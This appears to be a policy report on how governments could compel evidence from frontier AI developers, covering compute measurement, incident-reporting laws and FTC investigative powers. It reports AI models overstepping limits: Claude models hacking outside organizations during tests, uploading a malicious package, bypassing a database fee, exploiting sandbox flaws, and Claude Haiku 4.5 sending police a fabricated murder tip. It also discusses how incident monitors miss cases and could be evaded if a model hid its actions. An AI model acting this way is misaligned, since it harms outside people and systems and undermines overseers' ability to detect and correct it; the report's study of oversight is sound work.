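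Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer deliberately trained its model on another model's answers, because the web now contains a great deal of unlabeled AI-written text. Denain and Wu mention a finding by Andon Labs that GLM-5, a Z.ai model, often gives its name as Claude, Anthropic's model. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5 on Claude's answers deliberately, or may just have collected web pages that contained them. Z.ai's data logs and Anthropic's customer records might show which happened.

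### Reinforcement learning, use and distillation

Training compute became a popular threshold because larger runs had generally produced more capable models, but that link has weakened. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Data on the final run alone would therefore wrongly suggest that OpenAI was cutting back on compute.

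One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The simple formula does not fit this stage well, because the model generates far more text than it learns from. Utilization is also low, though the figure is uncertain. Denain and Wu use 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Suppose the developer in the example ran its 20,000 chips for another 30 days of reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization. The chip-hours would double, but the FLOP count would rise by only a quarter. California's definition includes those added FLOPs, but the extra month could improve the model by much more than a quarter.

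Training thresholds also exclude the compute used to generate a model's answers, which can be as large as the compute used in training. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the 200-billion-parameter model would use as much compute on its first 60 trillion tokens of output as it did in training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and use in 2025, so a regulator who counted only training would miss at least half of it.

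Distillation, or training one model on another's output, causes the largest mismatch. Anthropic said MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, training a 200-billion-parameter model on all of them would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the example run. The copying company would get some of the benefit of Anthropic's research while adding almost nothing to its own compute total.

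The European guidelines address part of this problem by counting the original model's compute when a developer makes a smaller version (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This works when one company makes both models, but a company that copies a competitor's model usually does not know how much compute the original took. An earlier version of New York's law, described by the National Law Review, also included distilled models, before the state adopted California's definition.

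A revenue threshold can also miss developers that spend heavily on compute. MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, far below the $500 million at which the heaviest duties in California and New York begin, but it spent $142 million on research compute over a similar period.

Training compute is still worth measuring because developers can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and because a very large run is hard to hide from a cloud supplier. It is more useful for deciding whom to question than for deciding which models are dangerous. An inquiry could also test other measures, such as total chip-hours, the amount of reinforcement learning, internal use and purchases of other models' output.

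### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from one another. Denain and Wu note that a competitor that learns what works could reproduce a leading developer's results for a fraction of the cost. A list of failed experiments would be especially valuable to competitors, who could avoid repeating them. The mix of training data is probably just as sensitive. Forlini quotes Anthropic's concern that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could "gain insight" into its compute needs.

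That concern also weakens the argument for keeping totals secret. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft already know much of what Anthropic buys from them, withholding the total from the public protects Anthropic mainly from smaller competitors. OpenAI has published its capacity for three years in a row and remains one of the largest developers. An inquiry could publish total chip-hours by category and keep individual experiments, data mixtures and contract prices confidential. The European Union already separates the two kinds of information, with a public summary of training content and technical details for the Commission. An inquiry could also delay publication, because a list of training runs from two years ago would be worth much less to a competitor.

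Outsiders cannot correct errors in evidence that is kept confidential. The utility record was persuasive partly because the companies had challenged it in public. Examiners could make confidential evidence easier to check by publishing their methods and error ranges, and by letting independent experts who are bound to secrecy repeat the calculations.

Security is a more serious objection, because a single government file describing every large cluster, its network and its weak points would attract foreign spies, who could learn more from it than from any one company. Hiding the locations of the largest sites would achieve little, since Epoch AI already publishes estimates for many of them by name. But examiners do not need the most dangerous material. They can calculate compute without copying a model's parameters or source code, and they can read job logs on the company's own computers and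 take away only the totals and a signed record of what they checked.

Copyright owners could use an inventory of training data in lawsuits, so a developer might call the inventory a trade secret when its real worry is liability. Keeping the inventory confidential would probably make developers more candid, but it would also withhold evidence from people whose work the developers may have used unlawfully. Congress would have to decide before the inquiry began whether courts could obtain the inventory, because developers would otherwise have a strong reason to fight the order to produce it.

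## What an inquiry could establish about AI incidents

An inquiry could learn a lot about how developers handled the incidents they noticed, but much less about how many they missed. When a utility paid a service fee, both the utility and its holding company recorded the payment in their books, which examiners could read years later. An AI incident may leave its only clear trace in the developer's activity logs, which the developer may delete before anyone reads them.

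### Records outside the developer

Some incidents leave records elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. Examiners could find out whose mistake it was by comparing Anthropic's logs with the partner's network settings, the contract and the messages between them.

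In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. PyPI should have its own record of that upload.

Other incidents are harder to detect from outside the company. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then searched the website's tip records and found an entry that matched Anthropic's record. The site had marked the entry as spam. Claude had left the name and contact fields empty, so nobody reading the entry could have traced it to Anthropic.

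Logs may also disappear before an inquiry starts. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers have postponed, require companies to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. A developer that applied that minimum to its own tests could delete a log from July 18, 2026 in mid-January 2027. If the new Congress authorized an inquiry in March, it would be too late to preserve that log.

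### What counts as one incident

The Philadelphia tip is a hard case for any definition of an AI incident. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions. But ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Read literally, they allowed what the model did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) nevertheless lists the case among forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have".

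A less forthcoming company could have omitted the tip from a list of rule violations without lying. An inquiry would therefore get better answers by asking about every unintended action that affected an outside person or system, whether or not the model's instructions allowed it.

Companies can also count the same events differently. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate test runs, which Anthropic counted as a single incident. Anthropic's first disclosure, in July, covered three incidents, or at least six if each run is counted separately. A competitor with the same history could therefore report twice as many.

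Near misses are even harder to count because nothing visible went wrong. Anthropic checked its recent internal tests and found mistakes in the setup of its sandboxes (isolated environments meant to contain a model). Models had used several of these mistakes but had not compromised any outside system, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. One company might log each case as a near miss, while another might log it as an ordinary software bug.

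### Incidents per run, per task and per hour

A count of incidents means little without a denominator, such as the number of runs, tasks or hours of use. Few companies publish one. Anthropic did in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found the three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). That is about one incident in 47,000 runs.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, the original three and one more, or about one in 120 million. This rate is roughly 2,600 times lower than the first, but Claude had not become safer. The wider search included training logs and many tests on other subjects, and in most of them Claude probably had little chance of breaking into anything. The first rate is therefore a better guide to the risk in cybersecurity tests.

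Even the first rate was incomplete. Anthropic says its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. One of them recorded the fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

It also matters whether incidents are counted per task or per hour, because agents are taking on longer tasks. Suppose an agent causes one incident in every 10,000 hours of work. That is one incident per 10,000 tasks if each task lasts an hour, but one per 1,000 tasks if each lasts ten hours. The rate per task is ten times higher even though the rate per hour has not changed. An inquiry should ask for both rates, with separate figures for testing, work inside the company and use by customers.

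### Why better monitoring can look worse

Suppose Company A and Company B each run a million AI agent sessions in a year. Company A searches all its logs thoroughly, while Company B relies mostly on complaints from outsiders.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Share the company detects | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents it reports | 80 | 30 |

Company B has three times as many incidents as Company A, but its report makes it look much safer. Comparing one company's reports over time can be just as misleading. If a developer halved its incidents from 100 to 50 and raised its detection rate from 20 to 80 percent, its reported total would double from 20 to 40.

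Examiners could correct for this by planting 50 realistic fake incidents in each company's logs and counting how many its monitors found. If Company A found 40 and Company B found 5, examiners would estimate that Company A had about 100 real incidents and Company B about 300. With only 50 planted cases, the estimate for Company B could reasonably be anywhere from 140 to 900, but even the low end is above Company A's plausible range of about 90 to 120. The method assumes that real incidents are as easy to spot as planted ones, which would be false if a model hid its actions.

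Random sampling, which the illustrative inquiry described earlier would use on activity logs, works only for fairly common incidents. Anthropic's wide search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. About 472 million other transcripts received no further review. If examiners read 3,000 of them at random and found no incidents, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000. That would still allow for about 470,000 incidents across the 472 million transcripts.

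The true number is surely far lower, but a sample of that size could not prove it. Examiners would do better to search for specific actions, such as submitting a form to a government website, and to check the results with a model other than the one under investigation.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and Europe

The three main laws on frontier developers all require them to report incidents, but they mostly cover severe ones.

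| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
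| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the Code |
| What the public sees | Annual anonymized totals | Annual reports from a new oversight office | No routine publication of incident reports |

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
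- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The four Claude hacks would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. A developer that learns of an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. California also lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

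New York's legislature had passed a broader definition in June 2025. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either was evidence of a greater risk of severe harm. That wording could have covered some near misses. The final version follows California's narrower approach but has a much shorter reporting deadline.

The AI Act requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can adopt to show that they comply, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines:

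| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers that sign the Code also promise updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They keep the documentation for at least five years. The Code is the most likely of these rules to cover hacks like Claude's, although a developer could argue that a particular intrusion was not serious enough.

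All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or of its model's part in it, so a company that monitors poorly can report fewer incidents without breaking the law. Fines also give a dishonest company little reason to report the incidents it knows about. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a large developer $5 million in lost business. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so if the developer sees a 20 percent chance of getting caught, the expected fine for concealing the incident is $200,000.

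Official statistics on AI incidents are not available yet. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to start its annual summaries until 2027, and New York's duty has not begun. California's summaries will be anonymized totals, so a reader who sees six incidents will not know whether one company had all six or whether other companies failed to look for incidents.

### Voluntary disclosures and incident databases

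Most of what the public knows about incidents at frontier developers in 2026 comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in September, according to Fortune. During a security test in May, Google's Gemini model entered three outside companies' websites by guessing login details. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

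| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude hacks three organizations | From April | July 30 | More than three months for the earliest |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 hacks another | January | September 9 | More than seven months |
| Gemini enters three companies' websites | May | By September 19 | About four months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | July 18 | October 9 | 83 days |

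The table includes only incidents that eventually became public, so the delays may not be typical. It would omit an incident that a company found and never disclosed.

Public databases depend on such disclosures. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone and links them to published reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on news coverage and separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could have occurred. Both are useful for tracking harms with a visible victim, such as a fatal crash or a fake pornographic image, and for finding similar cases across many companies and countries.

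These databases are much less useful for events inside a developer. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the Claude hacks, is dated September 1, a month after Anthropic's announcement, and mentions three affected organizations. Anthropic revealed the fourth incident eight days later. No database could have listed the Philadelphia tip before October 9, because even the police did not learn of it until that week.

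Databases based on news coverage also don't record how much AI systems are used, so they can't provide incident rates. Their totals rise when journalists pay more attention. If reporters covered a tenth of all incidents one year and a fifth the next, the total would double even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Researchers can use these databases to show that a kind of harm occurs, but not to compare the safety of two developers.

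### The false tip in Philadelphia

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip during an automated process in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website did not describe the perpetrator. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view could change with further analysis.

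Anthropic found the tip on September 28, shut down the process and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police say Anthropic told them on October 7 and met with them the next day. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic reported that it shared the finding on October 8, after completing its technical review. By the police department's dates, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another 9 to notify the police, a total of 81. The police called this a "two-month delay" and said it was unacceptable.

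Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, its 15-day deadline would have been October 13, almost a week after Anthropic told the police. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been October 1, which would have cut 6 days from the 81-day delay.

Neither definition covers a false tip that injured nobody, and the European definition probably does not either. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, also may not have used enough compute to count as a frontier model.

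A duty to search would have mattered more. If the law had required developers to check their agents' logs for unapproved contact with outside systems at least once every 30 days, Anthropic would have had to search by August 17. A 72-hour reporting deadline would then have required it to tell the police by August 20. This assumes that the search would have flagged a polite message on a web form, which is less obviously a problem than a stolen password.

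| Route | What it would have revealed | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as written | Nothing about the tip | Never |
| A duty to report any unintended contact with outside systems within 72 hours of finding it | The tip | October 1 |
| The same duty, with a log search every 30 days | The tip | August 20 at the latest |
| A one-time inquiry that ended in June 2026 | Perhaps the gap in the instructions, but not the tip | June |
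| A one-time inquiry that sent its questions on October 9, with 60 days to answer | The tip, the full instructions, and who knew what and when | December 8 |
| Anthropic's voluntary disclosure | The tip, its wording and part of the instructions | October 7 to the police, October 9 to the public |

Anthropic's disclosure was faster than an inquiry and went beyond what the law required. Anthropic also described several more serious cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 got around a fee to query a state agency's database. But Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request, and deliberately gave fewer details than it otherwise would have. It says these cases had "minimal real-world impact", but outsiders cannot check this for organizations they cannot identify.

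Examiners could ask those organizations directly and read the logs in confidence. They could also ask why the false tip came to light only on September 28. Anthropic had announced on September 9 that its search of 481 million transcripts had found no other cases as severe as the four hacks. The later discovery is consistent with that statement, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious. Examiners would want to know whether the search covered the run that produced the tip and, if so, whether someone saw the tip and judged it too minor to pass on. The answer would show whether Anthropic needed to search more widely or to escalate less serious cases.

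The January hack shows the risk of relying on sworn answers. If an inquiry had asked Anthropic in March 2026 to list every incident under oath, the company could honestly have left this one out, because it did not find it until August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. An inquiry that demanded the underlying transcripts as well as a list might have led to the same discovery, since employees would have had to look through material they had previously missed.

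### Candor and compulsion

Some safety experts would object that subpoenas make people hide their mistakes. They would point to aviation, where NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in confidential accounts of errors and near misses, and NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it did not involve a crime or an accident.

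An AI engineer might describe a sandbox failure in detail if she knew the report could not lead to punishment, but write only two vague lines if a prosecutor could read them. A company's lawyers might also advise staff to classify fewer events as incidents, which would make the evidence incomplete from the start.

The Federal Trade Commission sent its October demands to Anthropic and OpenAI five days after Anthropic published its report. The timing does not prove that the report prompted the demands, and the earlier hacks were reason enough for them. But other developers may conclude that publishing their mistakes makes an investigation more likely.

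But aviation does not rely on voluntary reports alone. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and can issue subpoenas. Pilots also have a reason to report their errors, because a controller or another crew may already have noticed them. An AI developer's errors often have no outside witness. The Philadelphia police did not know that a model had contacted them, so a promise of leniency would have given a secretive company little reason to come forward.

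Blame-free reports are also a poor basis for estimating how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to send them. A rise in reports may reflect more trust in the reporting system rather than more incidents. The reports are more useful for learning how things go wrong.

Congress could combine compulsion with protection by requiring AI employees to answer questions in exchange for immunity, as the 1914 law did for witnesses in the utility inquiry. It could also protect companies from fines over near misses that they report promptly. That protection would have to exclude deliberate concealment and harm to outsiders, or companies could escape responsibility for almost anything by reporting it quickly.

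Such protection would probably produce the most candor about events that only insiders know about. When an incident has already hurt someone, the victim has a stronger interest in the facts, and a subpoena is easier to justify.

### Questions for an inquiry and for continuous reporting

An inquiry is best suited to questions about how companies have behaved, because the answers change slowly and are often documented. Examiners could ask how long each developer keeps its logs, which sessions it does not monitor, and how often staff changed a test after a near miss. They could compare developers' rules for when an alert goes to an engineer, an executive or the authorities. They could also find out whether anyone had delayed a report because of a product launch.

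An inquiry could also cover near misses from before any reporting duty existed, provided the logs survive. If five developers had all had trouble with sandboxes built by the same supplier, each might consider its own case a one-off, but an examiner who could see all five would recognize a common cause.

Warning people who are in danger requires continuous reporting. Philadelphia needed to know about the false tip before a detective acted on it, and a company whose server Claude has entered needs to close the security gap that week, so a final report a year later would help neither. Measuring incident rates also requires continuous data, because models and their uses change so quickly that one year's figure is a poor guide to the next. A useful filing would give the number of incidents, the hours of use in each setting, and the share of planted incidents that the company's monitors caught.

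An inquiry could help design that return by testing definitions on real cases. Examiners might show every developer the same 100 anonymized events and ask each developer which ones it would report. If one company picked 20 and another picked 60, lawmakers would know, before collecting a year of incomparable figures, that their definition was too vague.

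## Who could compel the evidence today

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could start an inquiry into AI developers without a new law. Courts enforce its demands for evidence much more readily than they did in 1929. But the FTC can publish less of what it collects than it could during the utility inquiry, and since June 2026 the President has been able to dismiss its members at will. Congress, the Commerce Department, the European Commission and state attorneys general can compel some of the same evidence, mostly for narrower purposes.

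### Special reports under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the 1914 Act still lets the FTC demand special reports without suspecting a violation, as the FTC (2025) explains in a memo on its powers. The agency can question nearly any business except banks, savings associations, federal credit unions and common carriers. The Act now covers companies whose business merely "affects" commerce, so an AI developer could hardly repeat Electric Bond & Share's long argument that it took no part in interstate commerce.

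A company that objects can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the order. If the company still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance. The daily penalty for default also still applies. Inflation adjustments have raised it from the original $100, but even $1,000 a day would come to only $365,000 a year, a very small sum for a frontier developer. Contempt is a more serious threat because a judge can keep raising the fine until the company obeys.

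The FTC would find it harder to compel evidence from nonprofits. The FTC Act defines a corporation as one organized for its own profit or that of its members. This covers the companies that sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but a nonprofit evaluator such as METR could contest an order. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), however, the Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority over a nonprofit association that brought substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. The same rule would probably apply to an association of AI developers, whose files could be as useful as the utility associations' were.

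The limits on what the Commission can publish have tightened since the 1930s. The original Act let it publish whatever it thought served the public interest, except trade secrets and the names of customers. Congress narrowed this in 1980, and the current text, as GovInfo reproduces it, also bars the Commission from publishing "commercial or financial information" that is privileged or confidential. A developer would certainly argue that this covers what it pays for a chip-hour.

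The FTC can combine companies' figures before publishing them, but that does a poor job of hiding each company's figure when there are so few companies. If it published the total chip purchases of two developers, each could subtract its own and learn the other's. But the FTC can give confidential material to a congressional committee after notifying the company, and the committee can decide to publish it.

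Witnesses have also lost the automatic immunity that the 1914 Act gave them. Congress repealed it in 1970, and the FTC now needs the Attorney General's approval to compel testimony in exchange for immunity. Investigators who wanted engineers to speak freely about near misses would need the Justice Department's cooperation or a new law.

### Why recent studies stop at nine companies

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more recipients. The agency must first invite public comments for 60 days, and the budget office then has up to 60 days to decide. The process can take much longer. In September 2013 the FTC proposed to question about 25 patent assertion entities, companies that buy patents and make money by demanding payment from alleged infringers. It received clearance in August 2014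 and published its report in October 2016.

The agency has kept its recent studies small. It sent its AI orders to five companies in 2024 and seven in 2025. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to explain how they personalize prices and pay.

The illustrative inquiry described earlier would also be limited to nine recipients, leaving no room for data center operators or the firms that build safety tests unless the FTC asked them different questions. Another obstacle is that the budget office's rules presume that questions addressed to all or most of an industry go to ten or more recipients, even if the industry is smaller than that. An order to every frontier developer might therefore need clearance, although the FTC could answer that the relevant industry is all of AI, which has thousands of companies.

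The clearance requirement does not apply when an agency investigates particular companies for possible violations. The FTC sent its October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of such an investigation, and Curi reported that the agency would later send demands to other AI organizations. In 2023 the FTC approved a ten-year resolution that makes such demands easier to issue in AI cases, but only in nonpublic investigations. The FTC can therefore question more companies when it is preparing possible lawsuits than when it is gathering facts for lawmakers, but the public learns less from the investigations that precede lawsuits.

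### *Morton Salt* and *Slaughter*

Judge Knox had protected Electric Bond & Share's ledgers because he was suspicious of broad demands for information. The Supreme Court rejected much of that suspicion in *United States v. Morton Salt Company* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later told them to report how they were complying. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that an agency could demand information out of "nothing more than official curiosity", as long as the demand was within the agency's authority, reasonably relevant and not too indefinite.

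Because *Morton Salt* concerned companies already under an order, it left some doubt about whether the FTC could compel reports for general studies. The federal appeals court in Washington removed most of that doubt in 1978, when it upheld section 6(b) orders requiring hundreds of manufacturers to report their finances for each line of business. A year earlier, in *FTC v. Texaco*, the same court had held that a company objecting to a demand as too burdensome must show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts could not refuse just because a search would be large, though a judge might narrow the request.

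Judges can still consider an agency's motives. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for information from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI developer that had quarreled publicly with the White House could also try arguing that an FTC demand was retaliation.

The FTC has become less independent as its legal power has grown. President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. It held that Congress could not restrict the President's power to remove FTC commissioners and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United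 States*, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). That case arose from Roosevelt's 1933 dismissal of William Humphrey, the chairman whom progressive senators had distrusted in 1928. In May 1935, while the utility inquiry was still under way, the Court decided that Roosevelt had needed a legal cause to dismiss him.

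A president can now end an inquiry by replacing the commissioners who support it, or press commissioners to investigate companies the White House dislikes. The FTC is already closely involved in the administration's dealings with developers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). This probably helps the agency get quick answers while the White House wants them. The FTC would find it much harder to publish a report showing that the administration's agreements with developers had failed.

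### What two AI studies produced

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their AI partnerships. The orders covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The companies had 45 days to produce the agreements, explain the strategy behind them, and describe how the partners made decisions about new products and what they discussed at regular meetings. The agency also asked for their analyses of competition and for anything they had told other governments on the subject.

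The agency's staff published a report in January 2025, almost a year after the orders. If the companies met their deadline, they took only about an eighth of that time to answer. A shorter deadline would therefore do little to speed up a similar study unless the agency also had more staff to analyze the answers.

The report warned that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it costlier for developers to change cloud suppliers, and give those suppliers sensitive information. It described the deals' terms generally and did not print the contracts. No lawsuit or statute is known to have resulted from the report. The study shows that the FTC can use section 6(b) to obtain documents that lawyers on both sides have carefully kept. It is weaker evidence that the FTC could find a near miss in a test log.

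The second study began in September 2025, when the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The agency asked how they made money from users' attention, approved characters, and tested for harm to children before and after release. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak expected figures on how long each age group spent with the chatbots and how often their conversations had sexual themes. Outsiders could not measure either, so compulsory process was a good way to get the figures.

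By early December 2026, almost 15 months later, the agency had apparently not published a report on chatbots. In the meantime, Curi reported, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. The study may have helped the FTC's own work, but it gave those states and members of Congress no published evidence to use.

### A petition to repeat the utility inquiry

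In June 2022 the Center for Biological Diversity and more than 230 other groups and solar companies petitioned the FTC to investigate electric utilities again, citing the 1928–1935 inquiry as a precedent. They said utilities were obstructing rooftop solar power and secretly influencing politics. One example was Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility that gave $43.5 million to a group that ran advertisements praising state candidates. The petitioners wanted data from the utilities, recommendations for new laws, and a White House council like the one that advised Roosevelt.

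The FTC does not appear to have opened the inquiry, and a petition cannot make it do so. A Senate resolution had more force in 1928. The 1933 restriction on requests from one chamber is still law, but the House and Senate can together direct an investigation by concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. Democrats could try to pass one on AI after they take control of Congress in January 2027, although a Senate minority could block it. The commissioners, whom the President can dismiss, would still decide how thoroughly to investigate.

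### Subpoenas, surveys and lawsuits

Other bodies can compel evidence too. The table compares their powers with the FTC's.

| Route | Best suited to | Consequence of refusing | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC 6(b) order | Comparing several companies | Court order, daily penalties | A report without confidential business data |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Possible violations by one company | Court order | Usually nothing before a case or settlement |
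| Congressional subpoena | Executives' decisions, internal messages | Contempt of Congress, or a civil suit | Whatever the committee publishes |
| Commerce Department survey | Chips, data centers and other supplies | A fine of up to $10,000, or a year in prison | Mostly totals |
| European Commission request | Compliance with the AI Act | A fine of up to 3 percent of global turnover | Little, unless officials announce a decision |
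| State lawsuit | Harm to that state's residents | Court sanctions | Court filings and trial evidence |

Congress has the most freedom to publish. It can also subpoena nonprofits, and the Paperwork Reduction Act does not apply to it. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (January 1927), the Supreme Court confirmed that either chamber can compel testimony to help it write laws. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute someone for contempt, so a committee facing an unsympathetic administration may have to sue to enforce its subpoena.

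Enforcing a subpoena against a private company in court can take most of a year. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, about its screening of sex-trafficking ads. The subcommittee won a court order in August 2016 and published its report in January 2017. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2018.

Congress may be as willing to issue subpoenas for AI hearings as for the scandal over Nvidia's chip exports. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call subpoenas for Nvidia's board likely and expect many more once Democrats control Congress. Committees are good at questioning executives about a known event, as Hugo Black's committee was with the phony telegrams of 1935. But they have far too few accountants and engineers to audit several AI developers.

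Congress could instead create a temporary commission with its own staff and subpoena power, as it did in 2009 with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Congressional leaders appointed that commission's ten members, and the president could not dismiss them, although he can now dismiss FTC commissioners. The commission reported in January 2011, six months after the Dodd-Frank Act rewrote financial regulation.

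The Commerce Department can survey companies under the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant part. The same law was the basis for the department's abandoned 2024 rule on large training runs. Because the survey must serve national defense, the department could ask about computing clusters and chips more easily than about a chatbot's effect on children. It would also have to keep most individual answers confidential.

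The European Commission can demand documents and information from developers under the AI Act and fine them for incorrect or misleading answers. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, about 4,000 times what it would owe for defaulting on a 6(b) order for a year at $1,000 a day. But European officials have to protect trade secrets, and Congress has no right to the answers.

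Lawsuits can produce better evidence than a questionnaire because lawyers can question employees under oath and compare their testimony with internal messages. But the states' case against OpenAI is about consumer protection, so a judge would probably limit questions about training runs unrelated to the claims. The case could also settle before trial. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with tobacco companies required them to open millions of pages of documents to the public, and state attorneys general could ask OpenAI to do the same.

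### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

None of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress had become law by early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Main power |
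|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Mandatory standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

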